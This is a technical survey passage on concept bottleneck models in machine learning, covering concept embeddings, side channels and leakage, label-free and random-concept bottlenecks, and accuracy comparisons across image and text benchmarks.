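In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues compute two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence. A backbone first turns the input $x$ into a list of features $h$. For concept $i$, two small layers then compute

$$\hat{c}_i^{+} = a(W_i^{+}h + b_i^{+}), \qquad \hat{c}_i^{-} = a(W_i^{-}h + b_i^{-}),$$

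where the weights $W$ and $b$ are learned and $a$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each vector has $m$ numbers. A scoring layer, which all the concepts share, takes both vectors and outputs the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The model uses this probability to mix the two vectors:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}.$$

The label predictor is a single linear layer that receives all $k$ mixtures joined end to end. For the bird task, with 112 concepts and $m = 16$, its input has 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Joint training uses one loss for the label and another for the probabilities $\hat{p}_i$.

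Suppose $m = 2$, and for one photograph the "red wing" vectors are $(2, 1)$ for presence and $(0, 3)$ for absence. If $\hat{p} = 0.1$, the mixture is $(0.2, 2.8)$. A birdwatcher who can see that the wing is red sets $\hat{p}$ to 1, and the mixture becomes $(2, 1)$. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so the mixture for another red-winged bird might be $(5, -1)$, and the difference can carry information about the beak or even the species. With hard concepts, the label predictor would receive the same value for every red-winged bird. If the two vectors were the same for every photograph, the mixture would carry no more information than $\hat{p}$.

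Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also practise interventions during training, which they call RandInt. For each concept, with probability 0.25, the model uses the true value in place of $\hat{p}_i$. When it does so and the concept is present, the mixture is exactly $\hat{c}_i^{+}$, so the label error adjusts only that vector. This trains each vector to be useful without the other, because the label predictor receives only one of them after a correction. Corrections helped models trained without RandInt much less. Higher probabilities slightly lowered accuracy before correction, and the benefit levelled off at around 0.25.

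### How accurate are concept embedding models?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested their design on three synthetic tasks and two image datasets. In XOR, the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true. In Trigonometry, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers, and the label is whether the sum of the first two is positive. In Dot, the label is whether two hidden arrows point in broadly the same direction, and each concept compares one arrow with a fixed reference. For CelebA, they made each combination of eight facial attributes a separate label, giving 256 labels, but annotated only six of the attributes, so four labels remain possible even when all six are known.

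The comparison includes a hybrid model, which adds unnamed units alongside its concept scores to make its bottleneck as wide as the embedding model's. The opaque network has the same architecture as the hybrid but is trained without a concept loss. The table gives mean task accuracy over five seeds, in percent.

| Task | Opaque network | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Hybrid | Concept embeddings |
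|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

The biggest differences, on XOR and Dot, come partly from the linear label predictor. The XOR concepts are complete, so a small nonlinear predictor could compute the label from them exactly. On Dot, a nonlinear predictor could reach 75% from the two concepts alone, compared with the 48% in the table. Trigonometry is more informative about missing concepts. The signs determine the label only half the time, so a strict bottleneck can average at most 75%, as in the two-coin example. The hard model is close to that limit and the soft model is far above it. The soft scores must therefore encode the sizes of the hidden numbers as well as their signs,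 which means leakage alone closed the gap on this task, without any embeddings.

On the image tasks, the embedding model beat the opaque network by 3.7 percentage points on CUB and 3.8 on CelebA, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap on either. But the opaque network was trained without concept labels, and the comparison didn't include a multitask network to show how much those labels help by themselves. On CelebA the hybrid did about as well as the embedding model, so the improvement there probably comes from concept labels plus extra capacity rather than the pairs of vectors.

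The embedding model also needs far fewer concepts, which could save a lot of annotation. With a random 28 of the 112 bird concepts, *Concept Embedding Models* reports 76.8% accuracy for the embedding model, almost the same as with the full set, and 77.2% for the hybrid. The hard and soft bottlenecks lost much more accuracy. This difference suggests that much of the useful information is in parts of the vectors that no concept name describes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* tests this possibility by predicting the species directly from the embeddings. The vectors don't have to be long, because accuracy stopped depending much on their length at around 8 to 16 numbers per concept.

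Someone using a concept embedding model can inspect the $k$ probabilities and see which vector dominates each mixture. But the entries of the vectors have no names, so the label predictor's weights no longer show how much "red wing" counts towards a species. Editing one concept replaces its mixture with one of its two vectors and leaves the other concepts' vectors unchanged. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' tests, correct edits raised accuracy substantially, and a few wrong edits did less damage than in hard or soft bottlenecks. The researchers suggest that even the wrong vector carries information about the label. This protects the prediction against human mistakes, but the edit doesn't remove everything the model inferred from the image.

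### Side channels

A side channel computes extra values $z = r(x)$ from the input and passes them to the label predictor along with the concepts, so that $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z)$. In the hybrid model, which Mahinpei and colleagues proposed in 2021, $z$ is a set of unnamed units that learn only from the label error. Another version adds two predictions, one from the concepts and one from the backbone's features. The reader can then see how much each contributed to the final score, but not why the features contributed that amount.

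Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all these designs with one formula:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\,p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid c, z).$$

Concept embedding models fit it too, with the pairs of vectors as $z$. The Concept Memory Reasoner is a less obvious case. Its $z$ selects one of several learned logic rules, which the model then applies to the concepts. A reader can inspect the rule but not why the model selected it.

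Language models can also lose accuracy without such a path. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits a language model's internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. Removing the remainder lowered the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense sentence completion, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Random guessing scores 0.25, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over chance.

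A side channel doesn't make the concept predictions more trustworthy. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that concept predictors for synthetic images still depended heavily on irrelevant parts of the input when the model had a direct connection from input to label.

In a hybrid model, a reader can inspect the concept scores and their weights in the label predictor, but can't tell what $z$ means. Editing a concept's score leaves $z$ unchanged, including anything $z$ encodes about that concept. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, hybrid models were accurate before any correction but barely improved when someone corrected the concepts.

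### Training a side channel to respond to corrections

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that the problem lies in the training and not in the side channel itself. Its remedy is an extra loss, the label error after someone has set all the annotated concepts to their true values. For a hybrid model this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(c, z), y)\big].$$

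The label predictor then has to work with correct concepts, and the simplest way is to take wing colour from the wing concept and use $z$ for what the concepts leave out. On CUB with only 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units, a hybrid trained this way reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck with no side channel. Correcting the hybrid's concepts raised its accuracy further.

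The paper also compared the five largest weights that each label predictor gives to every species. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid's five matched the independent bottleneck's. Two independent bottlenecks with different random seeds shared 4.5, and a hybrid without the extra loss shared 2.0 with the independent model. This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts much as an independent bottleneck does. It is weaker evidence that the unnamed units matter little, because 500 small weights can add up, and the hybrid's 26-point advantage over the independent bottleneck suggests that they do.

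The extra loss covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept, but in practice people will usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that these partial corrections can make predictions worse. Suppose the label is whether the wing is red, and the side channel has learned to output 1 whenever the wing concept is likely to be wrong, which makes the label predictor reverse it. When the concept predictor misses a red wing, the side channel outputs 1 and the final answer is right. If a birdwatcher then corrects the concept, the side channel still outputs 1, so the label predictor reverses the correct value and gets the answer wrong.

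Verghese and colleagues prove that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even if the side channel holds nearly all the missing information and each concept's information stays in its own unit. They propose another loss that penalises any increase in label error as corrections accumulate. Together, the two losses made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

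### Residual stochastic concept bottleneck models

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the side channel change when someone corrects a concept. For each image, their network predicts a joint normal distribution over the logits of the named concepts and of the unnamed residual units. The model draws logits from this distribution, converts them to zeros and ones, and passes these to a linear label predictor. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how strongly each residual unit varies with each concept. When someone corrects the concept logits from their predicted means $\mu_c$ to new values $z_c$, the mean of the residual logits moves from $\mu_r$ to

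$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c - \mu_c).$$

Suppose a model has one concept and one residual unit, whose logits each have variance 1 and have a covariance of 0.5. Correcting the concept's logit from $-1$ to 3 raises the residual's mean logit by $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. If that mean was $-1$, it becomes 1, which corresponds to a probability rising from 0.27 to 0.73.

As Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters*, it is often unclear whether a real dataset's concepts are complete. Researchers therefore usually create incomplete sets by deleting concepts. Marcou and colleagues kept 22 of the 112 concepts in CUB and 9 of the 85 in AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs that succeeded the animal dataset of Lampert and colleagues. The table gives mean task accuracy over three seeds, in percent, with 20 residual units in the residual models.

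| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic bottleneck, no residual units | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic, without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ | 70.9 | 64.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
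| Residual stochastic, with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |

Deleting concepts lowered the accuracy of the two strict bottlenecks by 22 to 24 percentage points, while the residual model lost only 3.6 points on CUB and 1.0 on AwA2. On AwA2, the residual model did much better than a linear classifier given the nine true concepts, so much of its accuracy must come from information beyond those concepts. On CUB, however, the 22 true concepts are enough for 84.9% accuracy, so most of the hard bottleneck's errors come from predicting concepts incorrectly from the photographs. The residual units probably help there mainly by compensating for those mistakes.

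The residual model's 3.4-point lead over the opaque network on the reduced CUB task is uncertain, because the opaque network's accuracy is 3.8 points lower there than on the full task. Deleting concepts should not affect a network that doesn't use them, so something else must differ between the two set-ups. The residual model's 68.2% on the reduced task is roughly equal to the opaque network's 68.6% on the full task.

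Correcting all 22 concepts raised the residual model's accuracy above 90%. The intervention loss seems to contribute more to this gain than the joint distribution does. With 500 residual units and no intervention loss, corrections had almost no effect, although the model could still update its residual units. Marcou and colleagues note that the learned covariances may be too weak to change those units much, and that the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of units. A reader can inspect the concept predictions and see which residual units a correction will change, but those units are still unlabeled.

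### Keeping the side channel separate or small

One way to protect the concepts' role is to stop the side channel from duplicating them. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared three methods. The first penalises correlation between the concepts and the side channel. The second, whitening, transforms all the units to make them uncorrelated. The third penalises an estimate of mutual information, which is also sensitive to nonlinear dependence.

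After training, Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, and then with those of a randomly chosen image. If a model relies on its concepts, random ones should greatly reduce its accuracy. The datasets were CUB, the knee x-rays and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, and the groups serve as its concepts. Each cell gives accuracy in percent with predicted, true and random concepts, in that order.

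| Side channel | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Knee x-rays (OAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 20 / 1 | 75 / 99 / 2 | 69 / 96 / 39 |
| Unrestricted | 60 / 72 / 59 | 79 / 93 / 75 | 72 / 78 / 67 |
| Correlation penalty | 60 / 73 / 59 | 79 / 94 / 61 | 72 / 82 / 56 |
| Whitening | 60 / 68 / 59 | 79 / 96 / 60 | 71 / 90 / 38 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60 / 83 / 8 | 76 / 96 / 19 | 67 / 94 / 40 |

With an unrestricted side channel, replacing the concepts with random ones lowered accuracy by only one point on CIFAR-100 and four on CUB, so those models relied little on their concepts. Supplying the true concepts still raised accuracy by 12 and 14 points, so improvement after concepts are corrected doesn't prove that a model relies on them. The mutual-information penalty worked best. It didn't reduce accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it reduced it by three points on CUB and five on the knee x-rays, where the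 model ended up slightly worse than one with no side channel.

A side channel that contains nothing about the concepts could still decide most predictions, so Debot and Marra measure how often the predicted label stays the same when they replace $z$ with values that don't depend on the image. They call this share the Sidechannel Independence Score. On 1,000 test images, the inequality they use puts the measured score within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence, rather than the 2 points they give in their example.

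Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task with complete concepts. When Debot and Marra added a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions, the scores rose and the models responded better to corrections. The loss of accuracy can be small. A linear model predicting whether a CelebA face is young was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and its largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. Randomly switching off the side channel during training, as the CREAM model does, improved the scores less than the penalty did.

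Accuracy fell much more without the side channel when a linear label predictor had to add two handwritten digits. Although the concepts were complete, the linear models needed the side channel to be accurate because it supplied combinations of concepts that a linear layer can't compute. Models with a neural network as label predictor could be accurate without a side channel. Users of those models know that the answer came from the concepts but can't easily follow how the network combined them.

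Other researchers try to name the extra information or do without it. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) first fits a classifier to the named concepts and freezes it, then learns new concept vectors and a second classifier to supply what the named concepts miss. This order gives priority to the named concepts. The method then looks for names that fit the new vectors. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) train the bottleneck to imitate an opaque network's outputs, without a side channel.

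## Do concept bottlenecks keep pace on large tasks without hand-labelled concepts?

Concept bottleneck models built without hand-labelled concepts come within a few percentage points of opaque networks on ImageNet, and match them on some smaller tasks. But accuracy is weak evidence that the chosen concepts matter, because a bottleneck made of random words can do almost as well if the list is long enough. A stricter test limits how many concepts each class may use, which widens the gap a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others.

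Most of these models are post-hoc, meaning the builder freezes a trained network's backbone and adds a concept layer. The first post-hoc models needed example images for each concept. To add "striped", someone had to collect images with and without stripes and fit a linear classifier to tell their features apart. Later methods replaced the example images with text.

### Building a bottleneck from text

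In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet. They asked GPT-3, a language model, for the features that identify each named class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too similar to a class name, and concepts that CLIP hardly detected in the training images.

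CLIP also supplies the concept labels. It turns each image $x_i$ into a vector $E_I(x_i)$ and each concept phrase $t_j$ into a vector $E_T(t_j)$, and the score for the pair is

$$P_{ij} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j).$$

A high score means that CLIP places the picture close to the phrase. Nobody checks whether the concept is really in the picture.

The concept layer then learns to reproduce these scores from the backbone's features. If $h(x)$ is the list of $d$ features, the layer computes $\hat{c} = W_c\,h(x)$. Let $q_j$ be the layer's outputs for concept $j$ across all training images, and $p_j$ CLIP's scores for the same images, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training adjusts $W_c$ to maximise

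$$\text{sim}(q_j, p_j) = \frac{q_j^3 \cdot p_j^3}{\lVert q_j^3 \rVert\,\lVert p_j^3 \rVert},$$

where the cube applies to each entry. Cubing makes the clearest examples count most, since a score of 3 becomes 27 while a score of 1 stays at 1. Oikarinen and colleagues dropped every concept whose similarity on validation images was below 0.45, which left 4,505 concepts for ImageNet.

Finally, a linear layer predicts the label from the concept scores. A penalty in its training loss pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the researchers set the penalty so that each class kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights. A reader can then list the concepts that count for or against a class such as "lemon".

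The ImageNet model was right 71.95% of the time, 4.2 percentage points below the original ResNet-50's 76.13%. When Oikarinen and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 a final layer as sparse as the concept model's, its accuracy fell to 74.35%, so sparsity accounts for about 1.8 points of the gap and the concepts for the other 2.4. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the concept model beat the sparse ordinary network by 3 to 7 points. About thirty concepts per class were evidently more useful on these datasets than about thirty unnamed features.

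### Why random words can work too

Suppose a backbone produces two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and an opaque classifier's score for "lemon" is $3z_1 + z_2$. Now build a bottleneck with two irrelevant concepts, "emperor" and "statute", and let the concept layer compute them as $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. Since

$$3z_1 + z_2 = 2(z_1 + z_2) + (z_1 - z_2),$$

a label predictor that gives "emperor" a weight of 2 and "statute" a weight of 1 reproduces the lemon score exactly. The names make no difference, because the two concept scores together contain everything in the two features.

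Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. Take any linear classifier with weights $w$ on $d$ features, and replace the features with $k$ concepts, each a random weighted sum of them. The best linear label predictor on those concepts has an expected squared error of at most

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

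and of zero for $k \ge d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 2,048 random concepts are enough to copy any linear classifier built on them. The label-free ImageNet model has more than twice that many concepts. If their directions span the feature space, only the sparsity of the final layer stops the label predictor from copying the opaque classifier.

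Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with 2,500 random strings of letters, and then with terms from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear bottlenecks were still more than 85% accurate with either list, and changing the list made almost no difference. Tapli and colleagues conclude that a linear concept layer makes the model independent of its concepts. That is too strong as a general claim, because a model with 128 concepts on 1,024 features, like the label-free CIFAR-10 model, can't reproduce every linear classifier. But such independence is a serious problem for the long concept lists that large tasks tend to get.

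Even a list much shorter than $d$ may be long enough. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) note that a network's features usually don't vary independently. If the features all lie in a subspace with $m$ dimensions, $m$ random concepts are enough to recover them exactly. In their CIFAR-100 tests, named concepts from an annotated image dataset, a knowledge graph and GPT-3 did only slightly better than the same number of random ones.

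### Limiting the number of effective concepts

To make accuracy more informative, Srivastava and colleagues count how many concepts the label predictor uses. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{\lVert W \rVert_0}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\lVert W \rVert_0$ is the total number of non-zero weights. If one class uses two concepts and another uses one, the NEC is 1.5. To compare models at the same NEC, the researchers relax the penalty on the weights until the count is close to the target and then delete the smallest remaining weights. They recommend an NEC of 5, because a person can easily read five concepts.

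Limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) hurts random concepts most. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, random concepts reached 41.49% accuracy at an NEC of 5 and averaged 61.97% across six limits from 5 to 30. The label-free model reached 60.30% and averaged 67.92%. With five concepts per class, it trailed the opaque ResNet-50 by nearly 16 points, about four times the gap Oikarinen and colleagues had measured with 25 to 35 concepts per class.

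Srivastava and colleagues' own model, VLG-CBM, reached 73.15% with an NEC of 5, 3.0 points below the opaque network. VLG-CBM also starts with concepts from a language model, but an object detector, Grounding DINO, then looks for each one in the image and draws a box around it. A concept counts as present only if the detector is confident enough. This removes concepts that can't be seen, such as "loud music", which the label-free model had used.

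However, the detector looks only for concepts that the language model proposed for the image's true class. If "curved beak" is on the list for parrots but not for eagles, no eagle in the training data will be labelled as having one, even if its beak is visibly curved. The concept labels therefore carry information about the class, as De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. So the 3-point gap probably understates how much accuracy a model would lose if each label recorded only whether the named feature was present.

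The NEC also works less well when the backbone has already learned the task. On CUB, with a ResNet-18 trained to recognise the same 200 species, random concepts reached 68.91% accuracy with an NEC of 5, 15 points better than the label-free model and 7 points worse than VLG-CBM. With a CLIP backbone that had no such training, random concepts reached 25.37% and VLG-CBM 60.38%. The NEC is also a count per class, so the five concepts that explain why a photograph scored high for "lemon" don't explain why it scored lower for the other 999 classes, each of which has its own concepts.

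Showing only the top five concepts of a model trained without a limit is no substitute for training with one, because the omitted concepts can affect many predictions. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81% and 98% of the predictions of two other models.

### Learning from an opaque teacher

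Tapli and colleagues take a different approach to random words by putting a nonlinear step inside the concept layer, so that the layer no longer reduces to a single matrix that the label predictor can undo. With this change, the choice of concepts did matter, and replacing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. But accuracy remained around 60% on this 100-class task, so the irrelevant concepts still passed on a good deal of information.

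The nonlinear step also made the model less accurate with relevant concepts, at 82.27% compared with 87.96% for a linear one. Tapli and colleagues recovered part of the loss through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Their teacher is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the frozen backbone's features. The label predictor learns from the true labels and from the teacher's scores for every class. A common way to compare the two models' scores is

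$$T^2 \, \text{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(z/T)\,\Vert\,\text{softmax}(s/T)\big),$$

where $z$ and $s$ are the teacher's and student's scores, KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher's scores for "lemon", "orange" and "tennis ball" are 4, 2 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 with $T = 1$, and of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with $T = 2$. The student can learn from these that the picture looks more like an orange than a tennis ball, which the label "lemon" doesn't tell it.

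Distillation raised the nonlinear model's accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47% on ImageNet100, where the teacher scored 91.30%, and from 33.64% to 35.44% on Places365, where the teacher scored 47.33%. The student has no side channel, but its concept scores may still carry hidden information from the teacher, which Tapli and colleagues say needs further study.

The gap depends heavily on which vision-language model scores the concepts. The results above use SAIL. When SigLIP scored the concepts instead, with the same ResNet-50 backbone, accuracy rose to 90.12%, 1.2 points below the linear probe. With SigLIP scores and a stronger backbone, Meta's Perception Encoder, accuracy reached 96.14%, compared with 96.56% for the probe.

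It isn't clear that better concepts explain these smaller gaps. Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a concept list before training. They turn each image's 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and compute their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and can't exceed 4.61. On ImageNet100, the entropy with SAIL was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for a list about Roman law. With SigLIP it was 4.49 and 4.53, so the measure barely distinguished the two lists. The test with irrelevant words used only SAIL, so we don't know how well those words would do with SigLIP.

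### Using concepts the network has already learned

A language model may propose concepts that the images don't show or the backbone can't detect. Some researchers therefore look for concepts in the trained network first and name them afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the features $h$ as a longer list of units $u$, most of them zero for any one image, and then reconstructs the features from those units:

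$$u = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E(h - b) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_D\,u + b.$$

Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert u \rVert_1$. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes units towards zero. Ideally, each unit then responds to a single recognisable thing.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies this to CLIP. It uses the units directly as the bottleneck and names them by comparing them with words in CLIP's text space. De Santis and colleagues extend the approach to other backbones. They show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a unit and ten that don't, and ask for a short description. The description is only a guess about what the unit detects, so they have GPT-4.1 mark the described concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and train a new concept layer on those labels instead of using the unit itself.

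De Santis and colleagues found that their models consistently beat earlier concept bottlenecks that used equally few concepts. Engineers Ireland's account of the work describes models limited to five concepts per prediction, and quotes De Santis as saying that opaque models still do better.

*AnyBottle* (October 2026) reports a smaller gap. Its method starts with a frozen backbone, a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units and a teacher, which for images is a small neural network trained on the backbone's features. It then adds units to the bottleneck one at a time. In each round, it finds the images on which the current bottleneck is furthest from the teacher, and the parts of those images that the teacher relies on but the bottleneck ignores. Units that are active in those parts become candidates. If $R$ is the part of the teacher's outputs that the current concepts can't explain, and $c_j$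 lists the activations of unit $j$ across all images, the method adds the candidate with the highest score

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}.$$

In one round, for example, the method added a unit for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws. The label predictor then learns to work with any number of concepts, taken in the order the method added them, so it can stop early on easy images. It needed two concepts to identify a gorilla with 90% confidence and 14 to identify a polar bear with 95% confidence.

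The bottleneck was slightly more accurate than its teacher on three of the six image datasets. The difference was 0.3 points on Imagenette, which has ten easy classes (34 concepts), 0.3 on 15 types of machine (110 concepts), and 1.1 on 102 types of flower (166 concepts). It was less accurate on the other three, by 0.3 points on a mix of 20 animals and machines (76 concepts), 1.8 on ten dog breeds (37 concepts), and 2.2 on seven types of skin lesion, even with 447 concepts. These concept lists are much shorter than those used by earlier methods, but no dataset had more than 102 classes, so the results don't show that the method would match its teacher on the full ImageNet.

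High accuracy doesn't show that the method picked the right concepts. When the researchers added units at random, the bottleneck still beat its teacher on Imagenette, machines and flowers, though it usually needed more units. Careful selection mattered much more on skin lesions, where random selection fell 11.7 points short of the teacher. Much of the method's success there also came from adjusting the autoencoder to imitate the teacher before selection began, and without that step the gap was 12.4 points.

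The names can also be wrong. An automated system named one Imagenette unit "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although some of the images that activated it seem to show chainsaw handles. Someone can catch mistakes like this by checking a few dozen names by hand, but checking thousands would be much harder. Even a correctly named concept may be a shortcut that the bottleneck has copied from its teacher.

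The table compares the main results. All three ImageNet rows use the ResNet-50 accuracy measured by Oikarinen and colleagues as the opaque baseline. The AG News task is to classify news by topic, and the PubMed-20k task is to identify the role of each sentence in a medical abstract. The opaque accuracies on these two tasks are calculated from the gaps that *AnyBottle* reports.

| Concept model | Dataset | Backbone | Concepts | Opaque accuracy (%) | Concept-model accuracy (%) |
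|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free (Oikarinen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 128 | 88.80 | 86.40 |
| Label-free | CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 824 | 70.10 | 65.13 |
| Label-free | CUB | ResNet-18 | 211 | 76.70 | 74.31 |
| Label-free | Places365 | ResNet-50 | 2,202 | 48.56 | 43.68 |
| Label-free | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4,505 | 76.13 | 71.95 |
| Label-free, limited by Srivastava and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 5 per class | 76.13 | 60.30 |
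| VLG-CBM | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 5 per class | 76.13 | 73.15 |
| Distilled, SAIL scores (Tapli and colleagues) | ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | 4,751 | 91.30 | 85.47 |
| Distilled, SigLIP scores | ImageNet100 | Perception Encoder | 4,751 | 96.56 | 96.14 |
| *AnyBottle* | AG News | Gemma 2 2B | 94 | 90.54 | 90.36 |
| *AnyBottle* | PubMed-20k | Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 76.05 | 76.03 |

The opaque models in the last four rows are classifiers on frozen features. A network trained end to end on the same task might do better, so these rows may understate the gap. *AnyBottle* also tried a weaker teacher, a language model that answered without training on the task. On PubMed-20k, the bottleneck beat this teacher by 16 points but reached only 44% accuracy, while a linear probe on all the active autoencoder units reached 71%.

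### Accurate answers from wrong concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues (June 2026) provide the strongest evidence that a post-hoc model can be accurate with the wrong concepts. They used a synthetic dataset of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. Each image's true concepts are known and determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. After training each model, they replaced its label predictor with a fixed one that applies the correct rule to the predicted concepts. If those concepts are right, accuracy should stay high.

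| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy (%) | Task accuracy, learned label predictor (%) | Task accuracy, correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on the task's own images | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels on very different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP scores (label-free) | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85 | 100 | 4 |

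Every model solved the task almost perfectly with its own label predictor. With the correct rule instead, the VLG-CBM model did barely better than guessing, which would give 2.8%. Its concept accuracy was 85%, but most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector can be right most of the time while missing many of the concepts that are present. The label predictor seems to have learned which patterns of wrong concepts go with which class.

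Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the errors to two causes. The first is a difference between the images used to learn a concept and the images in the task. A "striped" detector trained on abstract patterns may not recognise stripes on a small square. They estimate this risk by training a classifier that uses the images' features to tell the two sets apart. The easier the sets are to distinguish, the worse the concepts tend to transfer. This measure's correlation with the actual errors was above 0.9, and it doesn't require any concept labels for the task.

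The second cause is systematic error in automatic labels. If $\tilde{c}(x)$ is the automatic label and $c^*(x)$ the true one, training on $\tilde{c}$ gives the same concept layer as training on $c^*$ when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes h(x)\big] = 0,$$

which means that the labelling errors are unrelated to the backbone's features. Random mistakes satisfy this condition, and the model trained with 25% random errors did indeed learn the concepts well. But if a labeller reports a boat whenever it sees water, the error is tied to the features for water, and the concept layer learns to detect water under the name "boat".

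These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary photographs. Grounding DINO learned from natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the unfamiliar geometric shapes on white backgrounds. The experiment still shows that a model can reach near-perfect task accuracy with concepts that are mostly wrong.

### Language models with concept layers

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to text. ChatGPT proposed concepts for each class, a sentence-embedding model scored each text against them, and a concept layer on top of a pretrained language model learned to reproduce the scores. The researchers compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa, a mid-sized language model, on film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news topics and encyclopedia categories (DBpedia).

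The concept models were 4.5 to 5 points less accurate on the first three tasks and 0.9 points less accurate on the fourth. Correcting the concept scores removed nearly all of the gap. The concept model then did slightly better than RoBERTa on Yelp and DBpedia and about half a point worse on the other two tasks.

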